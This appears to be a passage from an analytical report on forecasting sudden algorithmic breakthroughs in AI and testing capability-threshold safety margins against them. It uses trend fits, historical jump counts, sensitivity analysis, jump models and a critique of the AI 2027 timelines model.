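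Part of this gap of about twenty years arises because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment. The word "every" also sets a high bar, since one lagging occupation is enough to delay the date. But METR's report moved Lifland's median by about three years, and a revision of that size would still leave the panel's forecast in the 2040s. The two groups disagree mainly about how well progress in programming and research predicts progress in the rest of the economy.

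### How often was one algorithm the cause?

| Forecast | Before | After | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 to 2022: transformative AI | 2050 | 2040 | Faster progress and a lower bar |
| MATH contest, 2021 to 2022: best score in June 2022 | 13% expected | 50% reached | Known methods combined on a large model |
| Greenblatt, 2025: full automation of AI research before 2029 | 25% | 15% | Smaller gains than he had expected |
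| Greenblatt, 2026: the same | 15% | Just under 30% | Much better programming agents |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026: automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster progress, new measurement, a lower bar |
| Lifland, November 2026: superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | 2027 | Faster progress at Anthropic, probably mostly from AI |

No forecaster in these six cases moved a date because of one newly announced algorithm. Reasoning training came closest to causing such a change. It raised the hopes that Greenblatt gave up in August 2025, and it helped produce the programming agents that changed his mind again. nostalgebraist also uses it to explain the November figures. It led Bengio and colleagues to update the International AI Safety Report early, in October 2025, because a yearly report had become too slow. But most of its effect on dates came through later models and steeper trends, a year or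 more after o1.

Six cases are too few to establish a rate, and they come from a small circle of forecasters, several of whom read and influence one another. Secrecy also biases the count. Anthropic has not explained what human research produced the Mythos jump, and it withheld how much of its progress came from each of compute, data and algorithms. A new method could have been decisive in either case without outside forecasters being able to identify it.

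## Can the next advance be forecast?

In all six cases, forecasters revised their dates after seeing new results. But a developer who wants a safety margin wide enough for the next advance has to estimate beforehand how often large advances come and how large they tend to be. Nobody can forecast the next advance in much detail, because describing a new algorithm precisely enough would amount to inventing it. Forecasters have tried to estimate its likely timing and size from the trend in efficiency, the history of other technologies, the resources put into research, and expert opinion.

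### Extending the trend

New models usually have both more compute and better algorithms than old ones, so a forecaster first has to separate the two. In their study of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues did this with a simple equation for the capability $C_m$ of a model trained with $F_m$ FLOP:

$$C_m=k\ln F_m+b$$

Here $k$ is the capability gained from extra compute, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate $k$, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe, so that differences within each family came from compute. They had enough data for three families, all made by Meta, with four models in each. The average $k$ was 0.168. They then calculated $b$ for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

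$$e^{0.297/0.168}\approx 6$$

The answer depends heavily on which family supplies $k$.

| Family | $k$ | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

If compute adds less capability, better algorithms must account for more of the improvement, and because $k$ is in an exponent, a small change in it has a large effect on the estimate. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so the full range runs from 1× (no algorithmic progress) to 50×. Other ways of fitting the same data gave central estimates between 2.7× and 20×.

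Ho and colleagues also checked the result against individual models. They divided capability into narrow, overlapping bands, found the first model in each band, and looked for later models that reached the same band with less compute. The yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They trust this check less than their main estimate because a short gap between releases can inflate the yearly rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as one month of progress would give a yearly gain of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million-fold.

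Even a perfectly measured average would say little about the next step. All of these patterns average sixfold a year:

- a 16% improvement every month
- a sixfold improvement once a year
- a 216-fold improvement once every three years

The first would use up Anthropic's old 6× buffer gradually over a year, the second would do so in one step, and the third would exceed it by a factor of 36. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of pretraining looks more like the third pattern than the first.

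To test how well a trend forecast would have predicted progress after reasoning training arrived, Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. They found that it would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. An error that is small for a forecast of general progress may still be large compared with a narrow safety margin. When they fitted a trend whose slope could change once, capability rose by 0.35 units a year before spring 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. A forecaster who kept the earlier slope would underestimate capability by a further 0.34 units every year, which is more than seven months of progress at the long-run average rate.

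A forecaster who extrapolated the trend in pretraining loss would have been further off, because OpenAI's loss barely moved for almost three years and then fell steeply in 2026.

Trend data are more useful for noticing an advance soon after it arrives than for forecasting it. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues' method detected within two to three months that the rate of progress had doubled. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations that contained no acceleration. On the real data, it found an acceleration of 1.95×, just below their alarm threshold of 2×.

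### Counting past jumps

Other technologies have much longer histories than language models. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it came. If a quantity had been growing by $g$ units a year and then rose from $x_0$ to $x_1$ over $t$ years, the size of the discontinuity is

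$$D=\frac{x_1-x_0}{g}-t$$

In AI Impacts' example, a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that growth would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For trends that grow exponentially, the same calculation applies to the logarithm of the quantity. AI Impacts recorded every jump of at least ten years, and called a jump *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

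| Size of jump | All | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 14 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces the 14 large, robust jumps to ten events, since one event can affect several trends. The events include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons, and a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier materials.

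The size of a jump also depends on the curve a forecaster expected. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that steeper curve. AI forecasters also have to choose a curve, and those who already expect progress to accelerate will see fewer jumps.

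These counts give an average rate of about 0.1% a year for large, robust jumps in a trend, or one per thousand years. Pooling all the years gives 0.02% a year, because a few trends go back thousands of years with very little data. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. A forecaster who applied the 0.1% rate to one AI trend would expect about a 1% chance of a century-sized jump in a decade.

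Looking for ten-year jumps is the wrong test in a fast-moving field. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a ten-year jump is a 60-million-fold gain, and the transformer's advantage of about 77-fold would count as less than two and a half years. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump when AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom, won an image-recognition contest in 2012, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results for comparison. It also found none in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. An advance can be much too small for AI Impacts' list and still be large enough to eliminate a safety margin.

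The method still works if the forecaster raises the threshold to count only advances big enough to matter for a margin. From 2014 through 2025, language models had three advances plausibly worth around tenfold or more at frontier scale: the transformer, Chinchilla scaling and reasoning training. Three in 12 years is 0.25 a year. If such advances arrive independently at a constant rate, the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.73 a year, or from one every 19 years to one every 16 months. Counting mixture-of-experts models as a fourth raises the central estimate to 0.33 a year.

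Selection also biases this count. People study language models because they improved so much, which raises the estimated rate of advances, but companies keep some of their methods secret, which lowers it. Secrecy is harder to correct for, but a forecaster can reduce the first bias by choosing the fields and the minimum size of an advance before searching, and by keeping the fields where the search finds none.

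Some past jumps were foreseeable from a second trend. Grace explains that rockets in the 1950s were gaining speed faster than planes, but could not carry a weapon across an ocean until they were fast enough to travel that far. Crossing the Atlantic on an unpowered arc takes about 7,000 knots, far faster than planes flew at the time. Anyone who watched both trends could have predicted that the speed record would jump once rockets had the range. A training method with a steeper scaling curve than the old one gives a similar warning. A developer who records slopes as well as scores might see such an advance coming, but only once the method exists.

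### Measuring research effort

Regulators would have more warning of new algorithms if developing them required very large experiments. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tested whether it does in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper used.

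Most of the 36 innovations Barnett studied took a modest amount of compute to develop. The transformer paper used about $4\times10^{19}$ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP is 2.5 million times as high. Nine of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and nobody had to train a whole model to check the result. Barnett found that researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 if they had been limited to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s, which are data-center chips from 2022.

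Among algorithmic innovations that needed significant compute, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will take $10^{24}$ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a regulator could notice an experiment of that size more easily than a smaller one.

The catalogue leaves out most failed experiments, because papers rarely report them, and the compute needed to confirm that a method works at frontier scale, which can be much more than the first test used. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully. Barnett also excluded post-training and anything that closed companies didn't publish, so reasoning training isn't in the data. The catalogue shows that many groups have enough compute to make an important discovery, but it can't be used to predict which group will make it or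 when.

Economic models use research inputs differently, to forecast a rate. They estimate the returns to research with a ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$$

The value of $\rho$ matters most if AI takes over the research, because better algorithms then add to the research effort that produces the next ones. In the simplest models, progress accelerates without any extra hardware if $\rho$ is above 1 and fades out if it is below 1. If research inputs triple every year, a sixfold yearly efficiency gain gives a $\rho$ of 1.6. The ends of Ho and colleagues' range, 1× and 50×, give 0 and 3.6, so their data fit either outcome.

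Another reason to doubt the estimate is that some of the measured efficiency gain depends on scale. It appeared only because companies trained ever larger models after they had found a method, which they couldn't do if compute stood still. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months.

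His invented example shows how the bias arises. A company trains its best model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and the next with $3\times10^{25}$ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would take $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To measure the gain without extra compute, it would have to use the new algorithms to train a model with only $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the old algorithms need $2.5\times10^{25}$ to match that smaller model, the gain is only 2.5-fold.

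The yearly comparison overstates the gain by a third in this case. If advances arrive evenly through the year and their value rises as a power of compute, comparing every three months would cut the overstatement to about 7%. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure, and he asks them to publish the figures that would show whether he is right. His argument is also about the average rate, and a company that measures every few months can still be surprised by a method that arrives between two measurements.

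Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms suggest that the past rate of discovery may be a weak guide to the next advance, a problem that more frequent measurement doesn't solve. Larger training runs may make new kinds of algorithm worth finding, and also easier to find, because a method with a hundredfold advantage stands out even in a crude first version. The next set of discoveries might then be richer or poorer than the last. Garicano and Imas expect it to be poorer. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and that each unit of progress has required more resources than the one before.

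### Asking the experts

In contests and surveys, forecasters have mostly predicted results. Entrants in the 2021 contest on the MATH benchmark predicted a score, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave dates for AI that outperforms professionals. Neither group was asked how likely somebody was to find a training method as effective as a tenfold increase in compute, so expert judgement about algorithmic breakthroughs seems to have little or no scored record.

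A track record for forecasts of large advances would take a very long time to build. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a large advance each year, another gives 25%, and the second is right. With one yes-or-no question a year, the results would take more than 30 years on average to favor the better forecaster by 20 to 1. Asking about many smaller advances would distinguish good forecasters from bad ones sooner, but people who are good at predicting 20% improvements may not be good at predicting an advance as large as the transformer.

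The closest thing to a recent test is METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a smaller one. They study the question full time, so their surprise is some evidence that experts underestimate changes in the rate of progress, although the finding concerns one company's overall progress and not a particular algorithm.

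People inside AI companies can forecast better than outsiders because they may know about an advance years before its release. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and told reporters to expect extremely significant improvements in the medium term, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. OpenAI's president said the model came out of two years of research. Pachocki's forecast has held up well, given the company's results in mathematics since then. But he gave no number or date, so nobody can score the forecast, and executives often promise large improvements that don't arrive.

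Even an insider who correctly forecasts a better algorithm may not know what it will make possible, and forecasting a capability threshold requires predicting both.

### When AI does the research

The rate of 0.25 large advances a year comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. AI could make advances more frequent by running more experiments at once and by trying ideas that people had overlooked. The second matters more for sudden jumps, because if good methods remain undiscovered, a capable enough system could find several of them in a short time. Forecasters could not infer from the past rate that these methods existed.

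Pachocki's warning that an avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027 is based on this possibility. In his OpenAI essay, he writes that simple insights in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. He also points to mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before a stronger model began solving them one after another. The number of problems solved in the previous year would not have predicted this change.

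Training methods are harder to check than proofs because a computer can verify a proof with little computation, while researchers have to train models to find out whether a new method works. Pachocki himself notes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts the need for compute-heavy experiments among the strongest objections to runaway progress. Barnett's catalogue weakens this objection somewhat, since half of the innovations in it could have been developed on eight chips. But the other half needed more hardware, and the typical experiment keeps getting larger.

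The evidence so far is stronger for faster progress than for a rapid succession of large advances. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though he says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. Anthropic staff told METR that AI rarely made important contributions alone. If AI mainly produces small improvements, total progress could double while large advances remain as rare as before.

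Researchers disagree widely about what comes next. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* asks how much a million AI systems, each better than the best human researchers, would speed up progress. Some experts expect several years of progress in a single year. Others, including Naam in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, think some obstacle would stop the acceleration from sustaining itself.

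An algorithmic overhang could also bunch advances together. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that companies held back by a pretraining limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

A forecaster can allow for acceleration by letting the rate of large advances grow. If the rate starts at $\lambda_0$ a year and doubles every $d$ years, the expected number over the next $T$ years is

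$$N=\frac{\lambda_0\,d}{\ln 2}\left(2^{T/d}-1\right)$$

At a constant rate of 0.25 large advances a year, a forecaster expects 0.75 in three years. If the rate doubles every year, the expected number is 2.5, and if it doubles every two years, about 1.3. Nobody has measured the doubling time $d$ for large advances. Three events in 12 years are too few to show whether the rate was rising even before AI was used in the research.

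## How can an estimate be tested against an advance that has not happened?

Analysts can calculate how large an advance would have to be to overturn an estimate, even though nobody can say when the next large advance will come. This is a form of *sensitivity analysis*, in which analysts change an estimate's inputs and see how much the result changes. The simplest version can be done with a calculator, while the most demanding requires simulating thousands of possible futures.

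Most of the examples below use one invented estimate, in which a capability threshold lies at 30 times today's effective compute and effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Models would then reach the threshold in $\ln 30/\ln 12=1.37$ years, or about 16 months.

### One input at a time

The usual method changes one input and holds the others fixed.

| Margin | Yearly growth | Time left |
|---|---|---|
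| 30× | 12× | 16 months |
| 10× | 12× | 11 months |
| 100× | 12× | 22 months |
| 30× | 24× | 13 months |
| 30× | 6× | 23 months |
| 10× | 24× | 9 months |
| 100× | 6× | 31 months |

If only one input is wrong, the answer stays between 11 and 23 months. If both are wrong in the same direction, as in the last two rows, it can be from 9 to 31 months.

The method is good at showing which input deserves more research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple forecast with three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every 5 months, and that a 20-fold speedup would mean an automated coder. Together these estimates put the automated coder in May 2028. Shortening the doubling time to 3.5 months moves the date to November 2027, and requiring a 32-fold speedup moves it to September 2028.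 But if AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lower bound, the date moves to spring 2030. The present speedup therefore affects the date most, and much of the evidence for it comes from asking employees.

Analysts can also work backwards from the conclusion by calculating a *switching value*, the value an input would need for the conclusion to change. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's manual for judging spending proposals, requires officials to calculate switching values for the option they prefer. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an imaginary project with a £2 million initial investment and a net benefit of £582,000. The investment would have to cost 29% more to eliminate the net benefit, while equipment costs would have to rise by about 155%. An official with limited time should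 therefore check the investment estimate first.

Suppose an AI developer with the 30-fold margin concludes that no model will cross the threshold before its next review in six months. That conclusion would be false only if growth reached 900-fold a year or the true margin were below 3.5-fold. Both switching values seem far from the developer's estimates, but neither the growth rate nor the margin describes a sudden advance.

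### Everything at once

*Variance-based* analysis varies all the inputs together. A computer draws thousands of combinations, calculates the answer for each, and divides the variance of the answers among the inputs. For a forecast time $T$ and an input $X_i$, the two standard measures, known as Sobol' indices, are

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[T\mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},\qquad S_i^{\text{total}}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[T\mid X_{\sim i}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

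where $X_{\sim i}$ means every input except $X_i$. The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody learned the true value of $X_i$. The total index is the share that would remain if somebody learned everything else. A gap between them means that the effect of $X_i$ depends on the other inputs. *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017), which deals with flood protection, uses the method because changing one input at a time can overlook such interactions.

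In the AI example, suppose the margin is between 10× and 100× and yearly growth is between 6× and 24×, with all values equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The margin then accounts for 56% of the variance, growth for 42%, and their interaction for the remaining 2%, so a developer should work on measuring the margin.

But suppose a colleague thinks growth could be anywhere from 3× to 48×. Growth would then account for 77% of the variance and the margin for 20%, so the advice would reverse without any new evidence about AI. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which changing the assumed ranges also changed the ranking of the inputs.

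Most analysts still change one input at a time, which *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) calls a perfunctory test. *sensobol* (2021), which describes a software package for the fuller method, suggests that some analysts have never heard of the method or lack the skills to use it. Others avoid it for its "destructive honesty", because it can reveal so much uncertainty that policymakers have little use for the model.

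Neither method can find an advance that the formula leaves out. In the example, the shares for the margin and growth add up to 100%, so a sudden advance gets a share of zero, however likely it is. Widening the range for growth is a poor substitute for adding sudden advances to the formula, because the range would have to include steady growth of $30^{12}$-fold a year, or about $5\times10^{17}$, to cross the margin within a month, and nobody would choose a range that wide.

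### Adding jumps

The remedy is to write the jumps into the formula. Let the logarithm of effective compute $C$ grow at a steady rate $g$, and let large advances arrive at random:

$$\ln C(t)=\ln C_0+gt+\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)}J_i$$

$N(t)$ is the number of advances up to time $t$, which arrive at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and $J_i$ is the logarithm of the $i$-th advance's compute-equivalent gain. Both the timing and the size are random. With a margin $M$, a single advance within time $h$ is enough to take models over the threshold by then if its gain is at least

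$$k^*=\frac{M}{e^{gh}}$$

This $k^*$ is the switching value for the next advance. Over six months, steady growth gives a factor of $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, so the switching value is $30/\sqrt{12}$, or about an 8.7-fold advance. The switching value falls quickly as the period gets longer.

| Time until next review | Steady growth | Switching value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9× | 16× |
| 6 months | 3.5× | 8.7× |
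| 9 months | 6.4× | 4.7× |
| 12 months | 12× | 2.5× |

A good fine-tuning method can make a developer's estimate outdated before a yearly review, but it would take something on the scale of the transformer to do so before a quarterly one.

To turn the switching value into a probability, the developer needs the rate of advances at least that large. If they arrive independently, the chance of at least one is

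$$P=1-e^{-\lambda h}$$

If such advances happen once every ten years on average, the chance of one within six months is about 5%. If they happen once every two years, it is about 22%. The count of three roughly tenfold advances in 12 years gives a chance of 12%, with an interval from 2% to 31%. More careful mathematics won't narrow that interval much. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that fundamental breakthroughs are too rare to forecast easily from past trends, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers very large jumps rare but doesn't rule them out.

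Users of this model can easily count the same progress twice. If researchers measured the 12-fold annual growth over years that included a tenfold advance every four years, those advances contributed a factor of about 1.8 a year, and steady growth between them was only 6.7-fold. Without another jump, the threshold is then 21 months away instead of 16, and the switching value over six months rises to 11.5-fold. The average pace is still 12-fold a year, but the range of possible dates for reaching the threshold is wider.

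The delay between discovering a method and benefiting from it also affects the estimate. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that developers must fit a new method to their hardware and existing systems before it helps much. If that takes three months, an advance discovered in the last three months of a six-month period comes too late to have much effect within that period, and the chances of 5% and 22% fall to 2.5% and 12%. Outsiders can't make this correction, because someone may have found a method last month without announcing it.

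Smaller advances can also add up. Two threefold advances make a ninefold gain, just above the switching value. If threefold advances arrive independently once a year on average, the chance of two or more within six months is 9%, higher than the chance of a single large advance at the ten-year rate.

### Advances that arrive together

The formula for $P$ assumes that advances arrive independently. In practice, one new method often leads quickly to others. Suppose advances come in pairs, with the same average number per year as before.

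| What it takes to cross within six months | Average rate | Arriving independently | Arriving in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8.7-fold advance | One in two years | 22% | 12% |
| Two threefold advances | One a year | 9% | 22% |

Clustering of advances lowers the risk when one advance is enough to exceed the safety margin, because it leaves longer periods without any advance. It raises the risk when the margin can withstand one advance but not two, so a developer that has sized its margin for one large advance should worry most about clustering.

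*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a stronger form of clustering, in which AI does the research. Each improvement multiplies capability, and improvements arrive more often as capability rises. With the paper's illustrative settings, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Real capability can't become infinite, so that date marks where the equation stops being useful.

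Their formulas show how the size of individual improvements affects the uncertainty. In every row below, progress starts at the same average pace, equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Average time to the end date | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 months | 10% |
| 2× | 19 months | 37% |
| 10× | 25 months | 65% |

Short and long waits mostly cancel out when there are many small improvements, but a single wait can decide the date when there are only a few large ones. The date is even harder to predict when improvements vary in size. Replacing equal doublings with a mixture of small and large improvements can raise the 37% to about 49% without changing the average.

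Li and colleagues also found that the relative uncertainty never shrinks. With doublings, the central 90% of simulated dates run from about 10 to 32 months away at the start. When the next doubling takes a month on average, they run from about 2 to 7 months away, so the latest date in the range is still more than three times as far off as the earliest. If a government needed 12 months to prepare and wanted a 95% chance of being ready, it would have to begin while doublings still took 5.6 months. At a starting pace of 4.5 months per doubling, it would already be late. Li and colleagues stress that these are illustrations, not forecasts, and the calculation assumes that everyone knows the true settings.

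### When the threshold is wrong

So far the margin has been exactly 30-fold. Suppose there is one chance in five that the dangerous ability really appears at three times today's effective compute. Steady growth alone covers that in under six months. With large advances once in ten years, the chance of crossing becomes

$$0.2\times100\%+0.8\times5\%=24\%$$

That is slightly more than the 22% that results from making large advances five times as common. A developer in this position would learn more from testing the dangerous ability directly than from studying the history of breakthroughs.

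### Scenarios without probabilities

When nobody can defend a value for $\lambda$, analysts can set the probability aside and ask what would happen if a particular advance arrived tomorrow. In a *stress scenario*, they change the inputs to match that advance and check whether the plan still works. Stress scenarios are meant for rare outcomes with extreme costs, which, HM Treasury notes, confidence intervals often fail to capture.

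The table applies four such events to the running example.

| Event tomorrow | Time left |
|---|---|
| A method worth 10× works on existing models | 5 months |
| The rate of growth doubles, from 12× to 144× a year | 8 months |
| The danger turns out to begin at 3× instead of 30× | 5 months |
| The 10× method and the doubled rate together | Under 3 months |

If the developer needs four months to install stronger safeguards, its plan survives any one of the first three events but fails in the combined scenario. That scenario is plausible because reasoning training raised both the level and the growth rate. The developer can prepare some of the safeguards now without deciding how likely the combination is.

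The danger of this method is that people choose scenarios they already know how to handle. They should also include scenarios in which no advance happens. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would allow, or if it has no fallback in case none arrives by the end of that year.

### Keeping the runs that match

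Once new data arrive, analysts can test all the inputs together. They run the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs, discard the runs that don't match those data, and base their forecast on the rest.

In the jump model, one large advance can change a forecast much more than one quiet year can. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that 8.7-fold advances occur once every ten years on average and a 20% chance that they occur once every two. The chance of one in the next six months is then about 8%. If one occurs in the following year, the probability of the faster rate rises from 20% to 51%, and the six-month chance rises to 14%. A year without one lowers the six-month chance only to 7%, because such a year is likely under both rates.

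Lifland and colleagues used this filter to get their February 2027 median for a superhuman AI researcher, keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the median moved later, because most runs that matched only the November figure had been accelerating faster than the two figures together imply. The forecast can therefore change with the choice of observations to match, and a run that matches one observation can be wrong about earlier progress.

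Fewer than 4% of runs passed the filter, even in the project's most aggressive version. In the typical run that passed, AI was by September already as good as a median human researcher at choosing experiments. That fits poorly with Anthropic staff's account of AI as mostly an assistant, so some runs may have matched the speedup for the wrong reason. And if part of the acceleration came from Anthropic's late start on reasoning training, the 1.7 figure was too high and the filter kept the wrong runs.

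Waiting for better data may take too long. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an ideal observer must see to distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress. If each improvement is a doubling and the observer accepts a 5% chance of error, their approximation gives about eight improvements, though the approximation is accurate only for much smaller steps. Eight doublings would take about 17 of the 19 months on average.

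### When the shape of the curve decides

All of these methods take the form of the model as given. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal showed how much that can matter. The critique examined the forecast behind *AI 2027*, particularly the part that extended METR's time horizons until AI became a *superhuman coder*, better than a company's best engineers and much faster and cheaper.

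The forecasters started from tasks of 15 minutes, which AI completed 80% of the time, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 40% of the weight to steady doubling and about as much to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On that curve, even infinitely many doublings take a finite time:

$$4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{4.5}{0.1}=45\text{ months}$$

One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks 1.5 months long, and Lifland thought it would need to handle tasks ten years long. The table shows how long AI would take to reach each task length, excluding the further speedup the model added for AI's help with research.

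| | 1.5-month tasks | 10-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters' requirements differ 80-fold. This changes the date by 28 months if the doubling time is steady, but by only 8 months if it shrinks. An analyst who assumed shrinking doubling times and varied only the requirement would conclude that the forecast was robust, when that assumption had made the requirement nearly irrelevant. The starting point also has little effect on the most likely arrival date, which was still in 2026 when another reader reran the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, although the median moved to 2035.

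The 10% was one of the original model's most influential numbers. At 5%, the curve takes 90 months to reach infinity, and at 15% it takes 30. But the model used exactly 10% in every run that followed this curve, so its thousands of simulations never tested the effect of changing it. Lifland's updated version let the number vary.

Past data couldn't show which curve was right. titotal fitted the curve with shrinking doubling times and an invented alternative to the same METR results, each with three adjustable numbers, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. Yet by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, on which a superhuman coder would arrive anywhere from within a year to never. On the fastest curve, AI would meet both forecasters' requirements by mid-2026, but no model is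 known to have done so.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied in December. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), fixing one bug moved the median by nine months. All the corrections, including some from another critic, moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

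The project defended its curve of shrinking doubling times, though. Because METR measures tasks by how long people take, an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on this measure. If such an AI is possible at a finite level of effective compute, steady doubling must eventually speed up. Long tasks also rely on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on one should carry over to others. As for the 15 nanoseconds, the project answered that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the pace depends on how capable AI already is.

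This is a good argument that the curve bends somewhere, but it doesn't establish where, or support 10% in particular. The project admitted that it had spent little time comparing functions. Lifland later estimated the difficulty of different doublings without looking at what his answers implied. His estimates made each doubling about 7% easier than the last for short tasks and 30% easier for long ones, so no single percentage fits both.

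Changes in the model's structure have kept moving the dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier models had, largely because its estimate of AI's help before that point was lower. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues found that three ways of setting the requirement for an automated coder, based on time horizons, programmers' speed and company revenue, gave similar dates. They called this a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. But the three methods shared the rest of the model, including how AI speeds up research, and METR's findings contradicted that part less than three months later.

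A model can also assume that no further breakthrough will come. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's data, one for base models and one for reasoning, and forecasts a plateau in the near future unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. The model has no term for when that breakthrough might come. The plateau hasn't appeared so far.

When Epoch AI tested fitted trends on data left out of the fit, two separate straight lines predicted best on three of the four capability measures, ahead of smoothly accelerating curves. This supports the view that the pace changed in the past, but the lines cannot be used to predict when it will change again.

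### Advances outside the model

A jump model covers advances of unknown date and size, but only if they change the quantity it tracks. A developer in early 2024 might have measured its margin in pretraining loss and done everything described above, with random drops in loss as its jumps. None of its simulated futures would have included o1, which had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but was far more capable. The developer could have added that possibility in a few minutes, but only if someone had suspected that capability could rise that far with almost no change in loss.

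## How should the uncertainty be reported?

A developer who measured its margin in pretraining loss in early 2024 could have published an estimate with a narrow interval that gave readers no information about o1. To judge whether an estimate would survive a new method, readers need to know the rate of algorithmic progress it assumes and how large an advance would overturn it. They also need some reason to believe that the measured quantity still tracks the danger.

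### What one interval leaves out

METR gave unusual detail about its main estimate, that scores for Anthropic's models were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Its 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, covers *measurement error*, the variation expected if METR applied the same method to a different sample of similar results. But METR also had to choose which models to include and how to fit the trend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results of other choices. The last column shows how long a margin of 24 months at the old rate would last.

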